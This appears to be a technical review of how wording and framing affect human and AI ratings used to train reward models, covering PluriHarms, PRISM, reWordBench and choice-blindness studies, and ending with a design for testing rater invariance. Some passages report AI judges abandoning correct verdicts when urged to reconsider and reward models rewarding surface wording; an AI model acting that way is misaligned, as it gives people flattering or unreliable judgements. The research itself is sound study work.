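The individual swings are harder to interpret because no rater in PluriHarms scored the same prompt twice, which would be needed to subtract retest noise. The four pairs that the researcher judged to differ in harm allow a crude guess. On those pairs, 7.9% of raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. If that was noise, about as many raters probably moved by accident in the other direction, for a total of about 16%. On the "equivalent" pairs, 29% of scores differed by more than 15 points, so noise could account for roughly half of those differences. The guess could easily be wrong, since some of the 7.9% may have disagreed with the researcher about which prompt was worse.

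The swings suggest that some raters were less consistent than others. On the security pair, 22% of raters gave ratings more than 30 points apart. If this came from bell-shaped noise of the same size for every rater, about 54% should have given ratings more than 15 points apart, but only 37% did. Most raters barely changed their ratings while a minority changed them a lot, perhaps because they read the two prompts differently or had stopped paying attention.

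One rater gave one of the two reactor prompts a score of 100 and the other a 0. Ghafouri and colleagues think the rater constructed the judgement from surface wording, but the rater could also have misread a prompt or entered the wrong score. Incomplete preferences are a less likely explanation, because the rater would have to find every score on the scale acceptable.

### Whether the prompts were equivalent

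A request can't be true or false, so two requests count as logically equivalent here if every answer that satisfies one also satisfies the other. None of the three pairs meets this definition.

The bank pair consists of a question about which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs and a question about where its chief executive went to college and what he or she studied. The two questions have different answers. Raters probably gave them similar scores because both are harmless, and an average of 6.2 leaves little room for lower scores.

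In one prompt of the security pair, the user asks how a researcher would look for weaknesses in an app without exploiting them. In the other, the user claims to be studying security testing and asks for detailed steps. One rater could be reassured by the condition that nothing is exploited and another by the claim to be studying, so some of the large swings in ratings may reflect different views about what makes a request safe.

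Both reactor prompts ask for help running a reactor while defeating its protections, but they refer to different protections, and one describes its aim in terms closer to ordinary engineering. A rater who knows little about reactors could reasonably think one request is more dangerous. Even if an expert considered them equally dangerous, the wording could be evidence of the asker's intentions, which matter when judging whether an answer would cause harm.

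The way Li and colleagues built the dataset adds to the doubt. They had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 seed prompts, keeping the subject the same but making each version more harmful than the last. They then selected 150 prompts, at most two from any seed. Prompts with similar text may therefore be versions of the same seed written to differ in harm. Raters' average scores did tend to rise with the intended harm level (correlation 0.59).

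The researcher's judgements also fit the ratings poorly. The average ratings differed by 22.7, 6.3, 5.9 and 5.3 points on the four pairs that supposedly differed in harm, and by 14.9 on the reactor pair, more than on three of those four. Either wording had a greater effect than several real differences in content, or the reactor prompts weren't equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample of pairs is small and that other people should check the classifications.

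Their broader figure for PluriHarms is even less informative. They report that 36% of ratings across all seven pairs were inconsistent, meaning that a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. But in about 106 of these 240 cases, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researcher considered more harmful. An appendix to the same paper classifies those ratings as consistent.

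The pairs concern the wording of prompts. The raters saw no answers and had to imagine them, and two prompts can bring different answers to mind. The results therefore don't show how a rater would score two written answers that state the same fact in different words.

### Repeated exchanges in PRISM

In PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, 1,500 participants held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100 as they went. Some participants received the same answer to the same prompt more than once, so researchers can check for retest noise, meaning variation in a person's scores for identical answers.

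Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical but a participant's scores differed by at least 15 points. The differences averaged 35 points and reached 90. These cases show that some people give identical exchanges very different scores, but they can't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected them for the difference in scores. Calculating a rate would also require the number of identical exchanges that participants scored alike.

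The researchers attribute 25 of the 44 cases to participants who had no real preference and 14 to constructed preferences. They note that all 18 cases involving greetings and other generic exchanges fell into the no-preference group. That result largely reflects their method, which classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Greetings are probably also overrepresented, because a model is more likely to repeat itself word for word in reply to "Hello" than to a moral question. Only 4 of the 44 cases involved value-laden content, which worries Ghafouri and colleagues most.

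The participant may have seen an identical exchange in a different context each time. PRISM shows participants several models' answers to one prompt, so a plain greeting could seem better or worse depending on the answers beside it. The earlier conversation could also affect the rating, for example when a participant thanks the model for advice that turned out to be useless.

The paper's larger counts include pairs of exchanges with different answers. The researchers started with 136 cases in which a participant scored two similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. The prompts were identical in 135 of these cases, but the prompts and answers were both identical in only 65. So in more than half of the supposed inconsistencies, participants were scoring different answers, and a rater should score those differently if one is better.

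In a much larger count in an appendix, 55% of 43,933 pairs differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues say they matched these pairs by how similar the prompts were, and don't mention matching the answers. The rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are only loosely similar or identical. If participants were reacting to the wording of the prompts, the rate should fall as the prompts become more alike. It should stay steady if most of the pairs compared different answers.

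The claim that a typical PRISM participant contradicted herself on more than half of similar prompts probably has the same flaw. The median participant's rate was 56%, close to the figure in the large count and far above the 20% that the main text gives for all pairs. None of these figures is a valid measure of retest noise.

### What the 18.6% figure measures

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent raters reverses the majority's view of whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In this analysis, "inconsistent" has nothing to do with rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues used language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each theme in which a rater had scored at least five prompts, they calculated:

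inconsistency ratio = (variance of her scores within the theme) / (expected variance of an equally large random sample of her scores)

They treat a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. But prompts on the same theme can be very different requests, which a careful rater should score differently, and Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts ranging from harmless to dangerous.

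The table shows two invented raters who score the same five prompts, ordered from mild to severe. For both raters, the expected variance of a random sample is 800.

| Rater | Scores within the theme | Average | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates mild requests from severe ones | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Treats every request on the theme as very harmful | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 90 | 50 | 0.06 |

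The first rater appears to have no stable preferences, although she ordered the prompts sensibly and might give exactly the same scores if someone reworded them all. The second appears highly consistent because she barely distinguishes between the prompts. A rater who scored everything on the theme close to 0 would also have a low ratio, so the measure doesn't necessarily favour strict raters. In PluriHarms, however, low ratios tended to go with high harm scores (correlation −0.65).

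Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases raters towards leniency. The correlation could also arise because strict raters give many prompts scores near 100, where scores have little room to vary. Either way, removing raters with high ratios leaves a stricter group, which will classify more borderline prompts as harmful.

The effect is also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The researchers split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew groups of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the group scored it above 50. Compared with groups drawn from all raters, the majority view changed for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%) when they removed the inconsistent half, whose ratios were high, and for 11 when they removed the consistent half. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, although only the first measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent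 raters.

According to the same summary, filtering moves average ratings by more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the averages of the two halves of the raters. The average for all raters lies midway between them, so removing one half would move it by about 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that demographic and psychological traits barely predict a rater's inconsistency. Since they use the same ratio, this finding doesn't show whether wording influences some kinds of people more than others.

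### Changing the question, the scale or the medium

Neither dataset lets a researcher compare an answer that mentions 90% employment with the same answer reworded to mention 10% unemployment. A few studies instead keep the content fixed and change how people encounter or score it.

Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 15 people. One item tested the wording of the question by keeping the prompt and answer the same and asking either "How much do you like this answer?" or "How much do you prefer this response?" However, they report results only for two pairs of harm prompts. The average shift on those pairs was 17.7 points, and one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

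These results are best treated as a pilot. The reported spread implies average shifts of about 26 points on one pair and 10 on the other, yet only two participants, about 13%, changed a score by 15 points or more on either pair. A 26-point average shift would require those two to move almost the entire length of the scale and nearly everyone else to move just under 15 points in the same direction. The survey also appears to have reused the security pair, which shifted by only 1.1 points among the 90 raters in PluriHarms.

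*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, compared models trained on five-point, three-point and two-point ratings of toxicity. All 1,095 participants used the five-point scale. The researchers created the other versions afterwards by merging categories, and left neutral ratings out of the two-point version. The comparison therefore concerns the detail lost in merging. It doesn't show how the scale affects raters, who might have answered differently if they had been given a two-point scale.

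The evidence is better on how the medium affects ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) took 100 exchanges from PRISM, each with two competing answers, and converted the answers to audio with a speech program. They randomly assigned participants to read the answers or listen to them. After exclusions, 94 people remained, and about nine in each medium scored each answer from 1 to 100. Nobody used both media, so the study can't measure how much one person's ratings change between them.

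The readers and the listeners gave the higher average score to the same answer in 53 of the 100 exchanges, which is about what chance would produce. The medium didn't necessarily cause the other 47 disagreements, since many pairs of answers may have been so close that two groups of readers would also have disagreed. Agreement between single raters was low even within each medium, at 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, where 1 is perfect.

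Averaging the scores of about nine raters raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.81. If the medium made no difference, the expected rate at which the groups agreed on the winner could be anywhere from 50% to about 78%. The upper figure assumes that the averages are as reliable for the gap between two answers as for the scores themselves. They are probably less reliable for the gap, since part of the agreement on scores may come from some exchanges having better answers overall.

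Forty of the prompts made sense only in light of the previous turn in the conversation, and for these the readers and listeners chose different winners 68% of the time, compared with 35% for prompts that made sense by themselves. This pattern is harder to attribute to noise, which alone would push disagreement towards 50% but not beyond it. However, 40 prompts is a small group, and the result needs repeating.

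Listeners also scored the answers about 7 points higher than the original PRISM participants had, while readers' scores were almost the same as the original ones. A rise shared by both answers wouldn't change which one scores higher, and Broukhim and colleagues found no overall effect of the medium on the gap between answers. They did find effects on the gap for particular prompts, with a standard deviation of about 13 points. Their statistical model allowed for variation between ratings of the same prompt, so this result is stronger evidence of an effect than the 53% agreement.

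These effects cancelled out across prompts, whereas the swings on the security pair cancelled out across raters of that one pair. Collecting more ratings of the same prompt would reduce the influence of individual raters' swings, but it would only measure the prompt's own shift more precisely, so a reward model trained on those ratings could still learn that shift.

Presenting the answers as speech kept the words the same but changed more than rewording would. The advantage of longer answers was about 40% larger in text than in audio, perhaps because a listener hears a particular voice and can't skim. In their written explanations, listeners more often mentioned the user and help, while readers more often mentioned detail. The medium may have changed what people looked for in an answer, which swapping "90% employed" for "10% unemployed" wouldn't necessarily do.

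## Whether the effect reaches the trained assistant

Wording can change individual ratings without changing what an assistant learns. Training uses many thousands of ratings, and if wording leads some raters to score an answer too high and others too low, the errors may cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues consider two versions of this view. In the simpler one, most raters have stable preferences and their lapses average out at scale. Defenders of the stronger version accept that the lapses may follow a pattern but think developers already have the tools to handle it. For example, developers could extend the Bradley–Terry model with terms for each rater's reliability and each item's peculiarities.

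Ghafouri and colleagues reply that no single noise model fits every kind of unreliable rating. A rater with no view reveals nothing about her values, but one whose answer depends on the wording does reveal something, though it holds only under that wording. They also argue that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, so their errors don't cancel out. The paper's measure of inconsistency is too flawed to establish this, but average harm scores for the two reactor prompts differed by 14.9 points, which shows how a whole group's ratings can move in one direction.

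### Random flips and wording bonuses

The averaging view is right when labels flip at random. Suppose answer A's reward is 1.0 higher than answer B's, so 73% of raters would prefer A, and 20% of the labels then flip. A keeps 80% of its own votes and gains 20% of B's, for a total of 64%. The reward model learns a lead of about 0.57, which understates A's advantage but still ranks A first, and more data would make that ranking more certain. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original share, since (0.64 − 0.2) / 0.6 is about 0.73.

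Now suppose that no labels flip, but favourable wording adds 0.5 to how good an answer seems to every rater. If two answers have the same content, the favourably worded one then wins 62% of comparisons. The reward model's estimate of its advantage has a margin of error of about 0.4 after 100 comparisons and about 0.04 after 10,000. Extra data therefore only makes the developer more confident that one answer is better, even though the two have the same content.

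| Comparison | True lead of the first answer | Share preferring it | Lead the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1.0 | 73% | 1.0 |
| 20% of labels flip at random | 1.0 | 64% | 0.57 |
| Same content, first answer favourably worded | 0 | 62% | 0.5 |
| First answer worse but favourably worded | −0.3 | 55% | 0.2 |

In the last row, the reward model prefers the worse answer.

Modelling each rater's reliability would not correct this, because raters who share a bias agree with one another and would be scored as reliable. A term for the wording itself could correct it, if the developer marks which answers use the favourable figure, estimates the bonus they receive and subtracts it. But she would first have to suspect that wording matters, and the wording would have to vary independently of the content. If answers use the favourable figure mostly when the news is good, she can't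 tell from the ratings whether raters like the figure or the news. Subtracting the whole bonus would also discard any part of it that raters gave for a good reason, for example because the wording correctly suggested that a figure was unusually high.

### Whether the reward model can detect the wording

A wording bias does little harm if it favours good and bad answers equally often and the reward model cannot detect it. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.3, and the briefing on the rater's screen adds 0.5 to A for half the raters and 0.5 to B for the other half. A wins 69% of the votes in one group and 45% in the other, or 57% overall. The bias acts like random noise, so the reward model learns a lead of about 0.28 for A, close to the true 0.3.

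When the favourable words are in the answer, the reward model can learn that such words add 0.5 to the score, even if the data are balanced. Balanced data make this easier to learn, because the wording is no longer correlated with the quality of the content.

Training the assistant can then make the habit much stronger than the raters' own preference. Developers usually penalize an assistant for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard form of this penalty, full training multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by e^(reward lead / β), where the reward lead is how much higher the first answer scores and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If an assistant originally gives the positive figure half the time, and the reward model gives that figure a bonus of 0.5, full training raises the odds of the positive figure from even to e^(0.5/β) to 1.

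| β | How often the trained assistant gives the positive figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

With β at 1, the assistant reproduces the raters' 62 to 38 preference for the positive figure. With β at 0.1, it gives the positive figure almost every time.

### What happens when researchers rewrite the answers

Several studies have tested whether real reward models respond to changes of wording. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2025) examined an open reward model trained partly on 160,800 pairs of answers from which raters had chosen the better one. The reward model scored the raters' choice higher in 74% of pairs. The researchers then had a language model rewrite a random 1% of the pairs, changing the tone but keeping the meaning, and concentrated on answers that still seemed equally helpful and harmless. The reward model's agreement with the raters fell to 71%.

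They tracked five features of the text, and only changes in how positive it sounded clearly mattered. When the answer raters had chosen became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to disagreeing with the raters rose by a factor of 1.13. When the rejected answer became more positive, the factor was 1.12. (The paper's text attributes the second figure to chosen answers, but the coefficient is for rejected answers.) These effects are small. If 10% of pairs would have switched anyway, a factor of 1.13 raises the share to about 11%.

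The direction of the effect is consistent with a bonus for positive wording, but the study can't show that the bonus comes from raters. Nobody asked people to compare the rewritten answers, and some might also have changed their preference. The reward model had also been trained on the original texts, which may explain part of the three-point fall. Revel and colleagues suspect that its sensitivity to tone comes partly from its base model, the general language model it was built from, but they lacked the data to check. Further training on human ratings can even reduce the bonus for style. An earlier version of the same reward model, trained only on other datasets, scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher than other text, and training on the 160,800 pairs reduced this gap to 0.81.

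Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of change to an existing test of reward models. Each test item has a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, and the reward model should score the good one higher. Some changes paraphrased the text, while others added typing errors, put it in quotation marks or renamed variables in code. All ten leading reward models they tested became less accurate, and under some of the more hostile changes the models' accuracy fell below chance.

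In the maths questions, every correct answer originally appeared in one format and every wrong answer in another. When the researchers swapped the formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. A rater checking the mathematics has no reason to care about the format, so the reward model had probably learned a shortcut from its training data. The researchers also replaced letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets. If that changes a score, the cause must be the reward model, because no rater could have noticed the difference.

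Wu and colleagues blame overfitting, in which reward models learn accidental patterns in small sets of ratings. Even perfectly consistent raters wouldn't prevent this, because if each rater sees only one version of an answer, her ratings contain no direct evidence that a paraphrase deserves the same score.

They therefore added that evidence during training. For each prompt x and answer y with a human score s, a language model wrote a paraphrase y′, and the reward model R learned to minimize:

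(R(x, y) − s)² + α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))²

The first term penalizes errors in predicting the human score, and the second penalizes any difference between the predicted scores for the answer and its paraphrase. With α set to 10, the penalty for a one-point difference is ten times the penalty for a one-point error. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost when the researchers changed the text.

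| Type of question | Paraphrase, standard training | Paraphrase, equal-score training | Other changes, standard training | Other changes, equal-score training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 5.0 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Harder chat | 6.6 | 6.4 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Coding and maths | 4.9 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 |

The new training reduced the accuracy lost to kinds of changes it had never covered, but it helped little or not at all with paraphrases of harder chat, coding and maths questions. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts by about 2 to 6 points, so there was less accuracy to lose. On the altered texts, models trained this way were still 3 to 4 points more accurate than models given standard training, except on safety questions, where they were about 2 points less accurate.

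The researchers also used both reward models to choose an assistant's answers or to train the assistant. Answers from the new method won up to 59% of comparisons against those from the standard one. The language model that picked the winners had also written the training paraphrases, so a test with human judges would be more convincing.

This benchmark can miss framing effects such as a preference for "90% employed" over "10% unemployed". It mainly measures how often a reward model still scores the better answer higher after a change, though the researchers also looked at how far scores moved. If a reward model adds a bonus of 0.5 for every positively framed figure, neither measure would reveal it as long as the paraphrases kept the positive framing. Training the reward model to score paraphrases equally could remove that bonus if the paraphrases included swaps between "90% employed" and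 "10% unemployed", but it would do so even where one of the two figures gives a more accurate impression.

### Asking for the best and the worst

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, changed the user's question instead. They used ten open reward models to score one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest". They used every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 to 256,000 words, word fragments and symbols per model. They then compared the scores with published ratings of how positive or negative words are.

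When the question used "best", nine of the ten reward models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When it used "worst", the models on average distinguished more sharply among negative words, and five of the ten clearly did so individually. Many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few scored well on both, so the two sets of scores weren't exact opposites.

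These results don't violate description invariance, because "best" and "worst" call for different answers, and a fragment of computer code is a poor answer to either. Fine distinctions among bad answers may also matter little in a reward model, since "murder" and "rape" are both terrible answers to a question about the greatest thing ever.

Christian and colleagues suggest an explanation that is more relevant to rating. Developers ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse. In an earlier experiment they cite, people asked which of two holidays they preferred tended to pick the one with more strong points, and people asked which they would cancel tended to pick the one with more drawbacks, even when one holiday had more of both. If raters behave similarly, asking only for the better answer could leave reward models poor at telling bad answers from very bad ones, which matters for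 safety. The wording of the developer's question would then have affected the reward model through the raters' choices.

That remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not train reward models on answers to both questions. They also found signs of another source, the base models. More common words tended to earn higher scores even after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. This held in eight of the ten models for "worst", five for "greatest" and two for "best". Reward models built on the same base model also ranked words slightly more similarly than their scores on a standard test would predict. Raters had no obvious reason to reward common words, and the researchers suspect that this preference came from the base models.

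### Choice blindness and damaged labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers and then explained some of their choices. In four cases per person, the page asking for an explanation showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. People did not object in 91% of these 200 cases, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

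The participants' explanations suggest that their original choices meant something. In 34.5% of cases, the reasons they gave matched the answer they had chosen, and in 21% they matched the substituted one. Most of the rest were too vague to classify. Participants may also have missed the swap because the page no longer showed both answers. Since the swap came after the choice, the experiment doesn't show that the choice was wrong or that different wording would have changed it.

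Wu then measured how much damage bad labels do by training reward models of two sizes on the same 160,800 pairs as the tone study, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped at random. The average reward lead of the preferred answer halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. For small leads, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts halving at 25%.

Ranking accuracy fell much less. In the smaller model, accuracy on new pairs fell by 0.9 points when 10% of labels had flipped, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. This supports the averaging view for random errors, as does earlier work that Wu cites, in which reward models still worked with up to 30 or 40% of labels randomly flipped. But a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a large fall in the reward leads that guide training.

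Labeling errors did far more harm on close comparisons than on clear ones. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs where the preferred answer had the smallest reward lead nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while flipping the 30% with the largest leads left most of it intact. A small wording bonus would cause the more harmful kind of error, because it can reverse a close comparison but not a clear one. However, the experiment flipped every label in the chosen group. Raters with no preference would flip only about half of them, and a wording bonus would flip mainly those where the worse answer had the favored wording.

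In a final test, the damaged reward models picked the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and an undamaged one scored the picks. Flipping half the labels makes them random, and as expected, the picks were then no better than random ones, although the damaged model's own scores rose as it had more answers to choose from. More surprisingly, a reward model trained on such labels still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random labels contain no preference for length, so this tendency came from the model or its training and not from raters.

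None of these studies traces a framing effect from raters who see different wordings to an assistant trained on their ratings. They show that reward models respond to wording, that this sensitivity can arise even when it doesn't come from raters, and that a shared bias would be harder to remove than random error. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing inconsistent ratings, or giving them less weight, would produce a better reward model.

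### Replacing raters with AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters to judge outputs. This would reduce the problem if wording affected the models less than it affects people. The evidence so far shows that wording affects the models too, but not whether it affects them less.

*DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants. In one test, a short scene mentions people from two social groups, and a question asks which of them fits a description. The scene never gives enough information to tell, so the correct answer is always "unknown", and a model that picks a group is wrong whether the question is positive or negative. On average, bias towards stereotypes was twice as large for negative questions. On questions about disability, one model's bias score was −13 when the question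 was positive (against the stereotype) and 28 when it was negative (towards it).

Positive wording was sometimes worse. In one test, the same model gave harmful replies to 8.8% of positively worded prompts and 3.5% of negatively worded ones, perhaps because a stereotype is harder to recognize in a compliment. A correction that only made models more careful with negative wording would therefore miss harmful replies to positive wording.

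Lim and colleagues reduced the gap between wordings by having each model consider the opposite wording, write itself guidelines for a fair answer, and then revise its first reply. This cut the gap by 92% on average in the test with two social groups. Druckman's human participants also became more consistent when they read both wordings before answering. Lim's method requires extra computation for every question. Lim's study tested models that answer questions, not models that rate answers, and it didn't put the same questions to people.

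Moral questions produce similar shifts. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that someone should take an action or, in other trials, that the person should not. Four small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time but disagreed with "should not" 77% of the time, so they often rejected both. This can be consistent, since an action may be allowed but not required, but people who read 198 of the replies found only one that explicitly took this position.

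Removing the randomness from the models' replies didn't reduce the effect, so it wasn't random noise that repeating the question would average out. A version of one commercial model that reasoned before answering was 57% less sensitive to wording than the version that didn't. Elkins and Chun also tried to replace their human readers with an AI judge, but it tended to record refusals to take a side as agreement or disagreement. A developer who used such a judge would lose the cases with no preference to report.

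A judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges on ten questions, with two sets of instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. For several questions, the answer that won most of the 20 trials changed with the instructions, though ten questions are too few to estimate how often this happens in general. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge may score one answer higher but choose the other in a direct comparison. On easier questions, judges generally became less consistent between the two methods when they had to answer without explaining their reasons first.

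A judge may have learned these habits from human ratings, but language models also make such errors on questions that don't involve values. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) gave models simple numerical comparisons in which the right answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording of the question shifted their answers in predictable directions. Better ratings of value-laden answers might therefore not fix these errors.

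Direct comparisons with people are scarce and uneven. In the choice-blindness study, nine of fifteen AI judges almost always objected when told that they had chosen the other answer, while people objected only 9% of the time. But the judges' original choice and reasons were still in their context. When Wu limited the first reply to a bare choice, one judge's acceptance of the false claims rose from 1.5% to 52%. Judges that notice a swap can also change their verdicts for no good reason. When someone correctly stated the judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical judge changed its verdict 91% of the time.

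People can be consistent too. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored 300 AI answers, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.967. They all read the same text, so the correlation doesn't show how they would respond to different wordings. To find out whether AI judges are more consistent than people, researchers would have to give both groups the same reworded answers.

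Using only one judge would remove a protection that a group of raters provides, even if that judge were no more sensitive to wording than the average person. Suppose the bonus for positive wording varies evenly from −0.5 to 1.5 across a hundred people. A reward model trained on all their ratings would learn a bonus of a little under 0.5, because some of their reactions offset others. A developer who uses one judge gets that judge's bonus, whatever it is, in every comparison.

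## What invariance to ask of raters and how to test for it

A developer can't test human or AI judges for errors until she has decided which changes in a rating count as errors. That depends on what she asks them to judge. For example, what she asks determines whether they should give the same rating to the two replies about programme A, one stating that 90% of the workforce would have jobs and the other that 10% would not.

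| What the rater judges | Should the rating be the same for both wordings? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the figure is correct | Yes | Both figures are true or both are false |
| Whether the reply is clear, free of slant and suited to the user's question | Not necessarily | The wording is part of what she is judging |
| Whether programme A is a good policy | Yes | The policy is the same |
| Any of these, after the developer rewords the rating question | Yes, unless the new question asks for something else | The task is the same |

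(In the last row, the two wordings are those of the rating question, and the reply stays the same.)

Supporters of strict invariance would worry most about accepting slant and fit as reasons for a preference, because a rater who just likes positive figures can always call the other reply slanted. The developer can check for this by changing the user's question. A rater who prefers "10% unemployed" when the user asks about unemployment should prefer "90% employed" when the user asks about employment. If she prefers the positive figure both times, she isn't choosing by fit to the question.

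People who think wording carries information would object to the first row if the developer asked whether the reply was "accurate", because accuracy could include the impression the reply leaves. Where employment is normally 97%, "90% employed" is true but may suggest that the economy is doing well. The developer can ask separately whether the figure is correct and whether the reply would mislead the user, and require the same answer for both wordings only on correctness. The same people would accept the third row only for raters who know the usual level of employment, because other raters can learn something about the policy from the choice of figure.

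The third row is also too strict for a rater with no settled preference, who only has to keep her scores within the range that her values allow. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues suggest in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that people could give imprecise ratings, such as "between 7 and 9". A rater who answers "6 to 8" under one wording and "7 to 9" under the other hasn't contradicted herself, because 7 and 8 fit both answers. Answers of "3 to 4" and "7 to 9" would conflict, because no score fits both.

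Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option that raters can use without penalty. It would also help with questions of fact, because a rater who doesn't know whether the employment figure is correct could say so. But having no settled preference doesn't justify calling one wording true and the other false.

### When a new question is a different task

Small changes to the wording of a rating question can change its meaning. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) contrasts asking which output best fits company policy, whether most people would find an output offensive, and whether the system should be able to produce it. A rater can think that most people would find an output offensive but that the system should still be able to produce it, so different answers to those two questions are not a framing effect.

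Ghafouri and colleagues treat "accurate and complete" as an invalid rewording of "accurate" because it adds a second criterion. They accept asking how dangerous a prompt is instead of how harmful. But a request for a racist joke could be harmful without being dangerous, so raters who scored it differently under the two questions might be answering both correctly.

Telling raters what their answers are for can also change the task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people adjusted their ratings when they believed the ratings would shape a learning system. Some overrode their own judgement to teach the system a norm they wanted it to follow.

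Coyne uses such questions to distinguish three roles for raters, and what a developer may do when ratings shift with the wording depends on the role. If raters stand in for the developer, she can decide whether wording should matter and overrule raters who disagree. If raters provide evidence, a shift makes their evidence about a fact less reliable, but it may be a true finding about what a community thinks, because the community itself may be more hostile to "10% unemployed" than to "90% employed". If the developer gives a representative panel the authority to decide how an assistant should behave, she can't discard the panel's decision just because it changed with the wording, but she can show the panel both wordings and ask it to decide again.

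The instructions given to raters also matter. If a developer tells raters to reward an encouraging tone, those who prefer "90% employed" may only be following that instruction. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) points out that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour. It reviews OpenAI's public reports and documentation from 2017 onwards and concludes that the company discloses too little for outsiders to evaluate whose values its systems reflect.

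OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. But the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that outsiders don't know exactly how that document carries over into data collection. A published rule favouring neutral wording would therefore not show that raters were told to reward it. Anyone testing for framing effects needs the instructions raters were given.

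### Each rater or the average

A developer can require each rater to give both wordings the same score, or require only that the average score stay the same. The average can stay the same while most raters change their scores. Suppose switching to the positive wording changes raters' scores by amounts that follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average score then stays the same, but individual scores rise or fall by about 12 points on average, and about a third change by more than 15.

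The requirement on each rater is about what she should do. No rater controls the average, so the requirement on the average can only be a standard for the data. It matters because a shift shared across raters harms training.

Individual reactions matter less when more raters judge each item. With the spread above, they would typically throw off the average of five raters by about 7 points, and the average of a hundred by 1.5. A developer with many ratings of each item can therefore concentrate on the average, but one who relies on a few experts or trains a separate reward model for each user needs each rater to be consistent.

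The average rating also has to stay the same across equivalent wordings within each kind of item. If positive wording adds 10 points to ratings of answers about medicine and takes 10 points from ratings of answers about the economy, the overall average may not change, but a reward model can still learn a separate shift for each subject.

### Designing the test

The same raters have to score both wordings to show how each rater reacts to the change. The developer could hold two sessions a week apart, showing half the raters "90% employed" in the first session and "10% unemployed" in the second, and the other half the reverse. Each session would include many unrelated items, so that raters are less likely to recognize the pair and copy their earlier score. Some items would appear unchanged in both sessions to measure how much scores vary when the wording stays the same.

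Balancing the order removes any general drift in the scores. Suppose the positive wording adds 5 points and everyone scores 4 points lower in the second session. Raters who see the positive wording first will score it 9 points higher than the negative one, and the others will score it 1 point higher. With equal groups, the average difference is 5 points, which is the true shift.

Balancing can't remove the effect of memory. To check for it, the developer can compare the two groups' scores from the first session, before anyone has seen the other wording. If the shift is much larger there than in the full comparison, some raters have probably matched their second score to their first.

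The number of raters needed depends on how much the differences between their two scores vary. Suppose that these differences have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the shift she wants to detect would quadruple the number of raters she needs. By the same formula, with 15 people, the number Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed, she could reliably detect only shifts of about 18 points or more.

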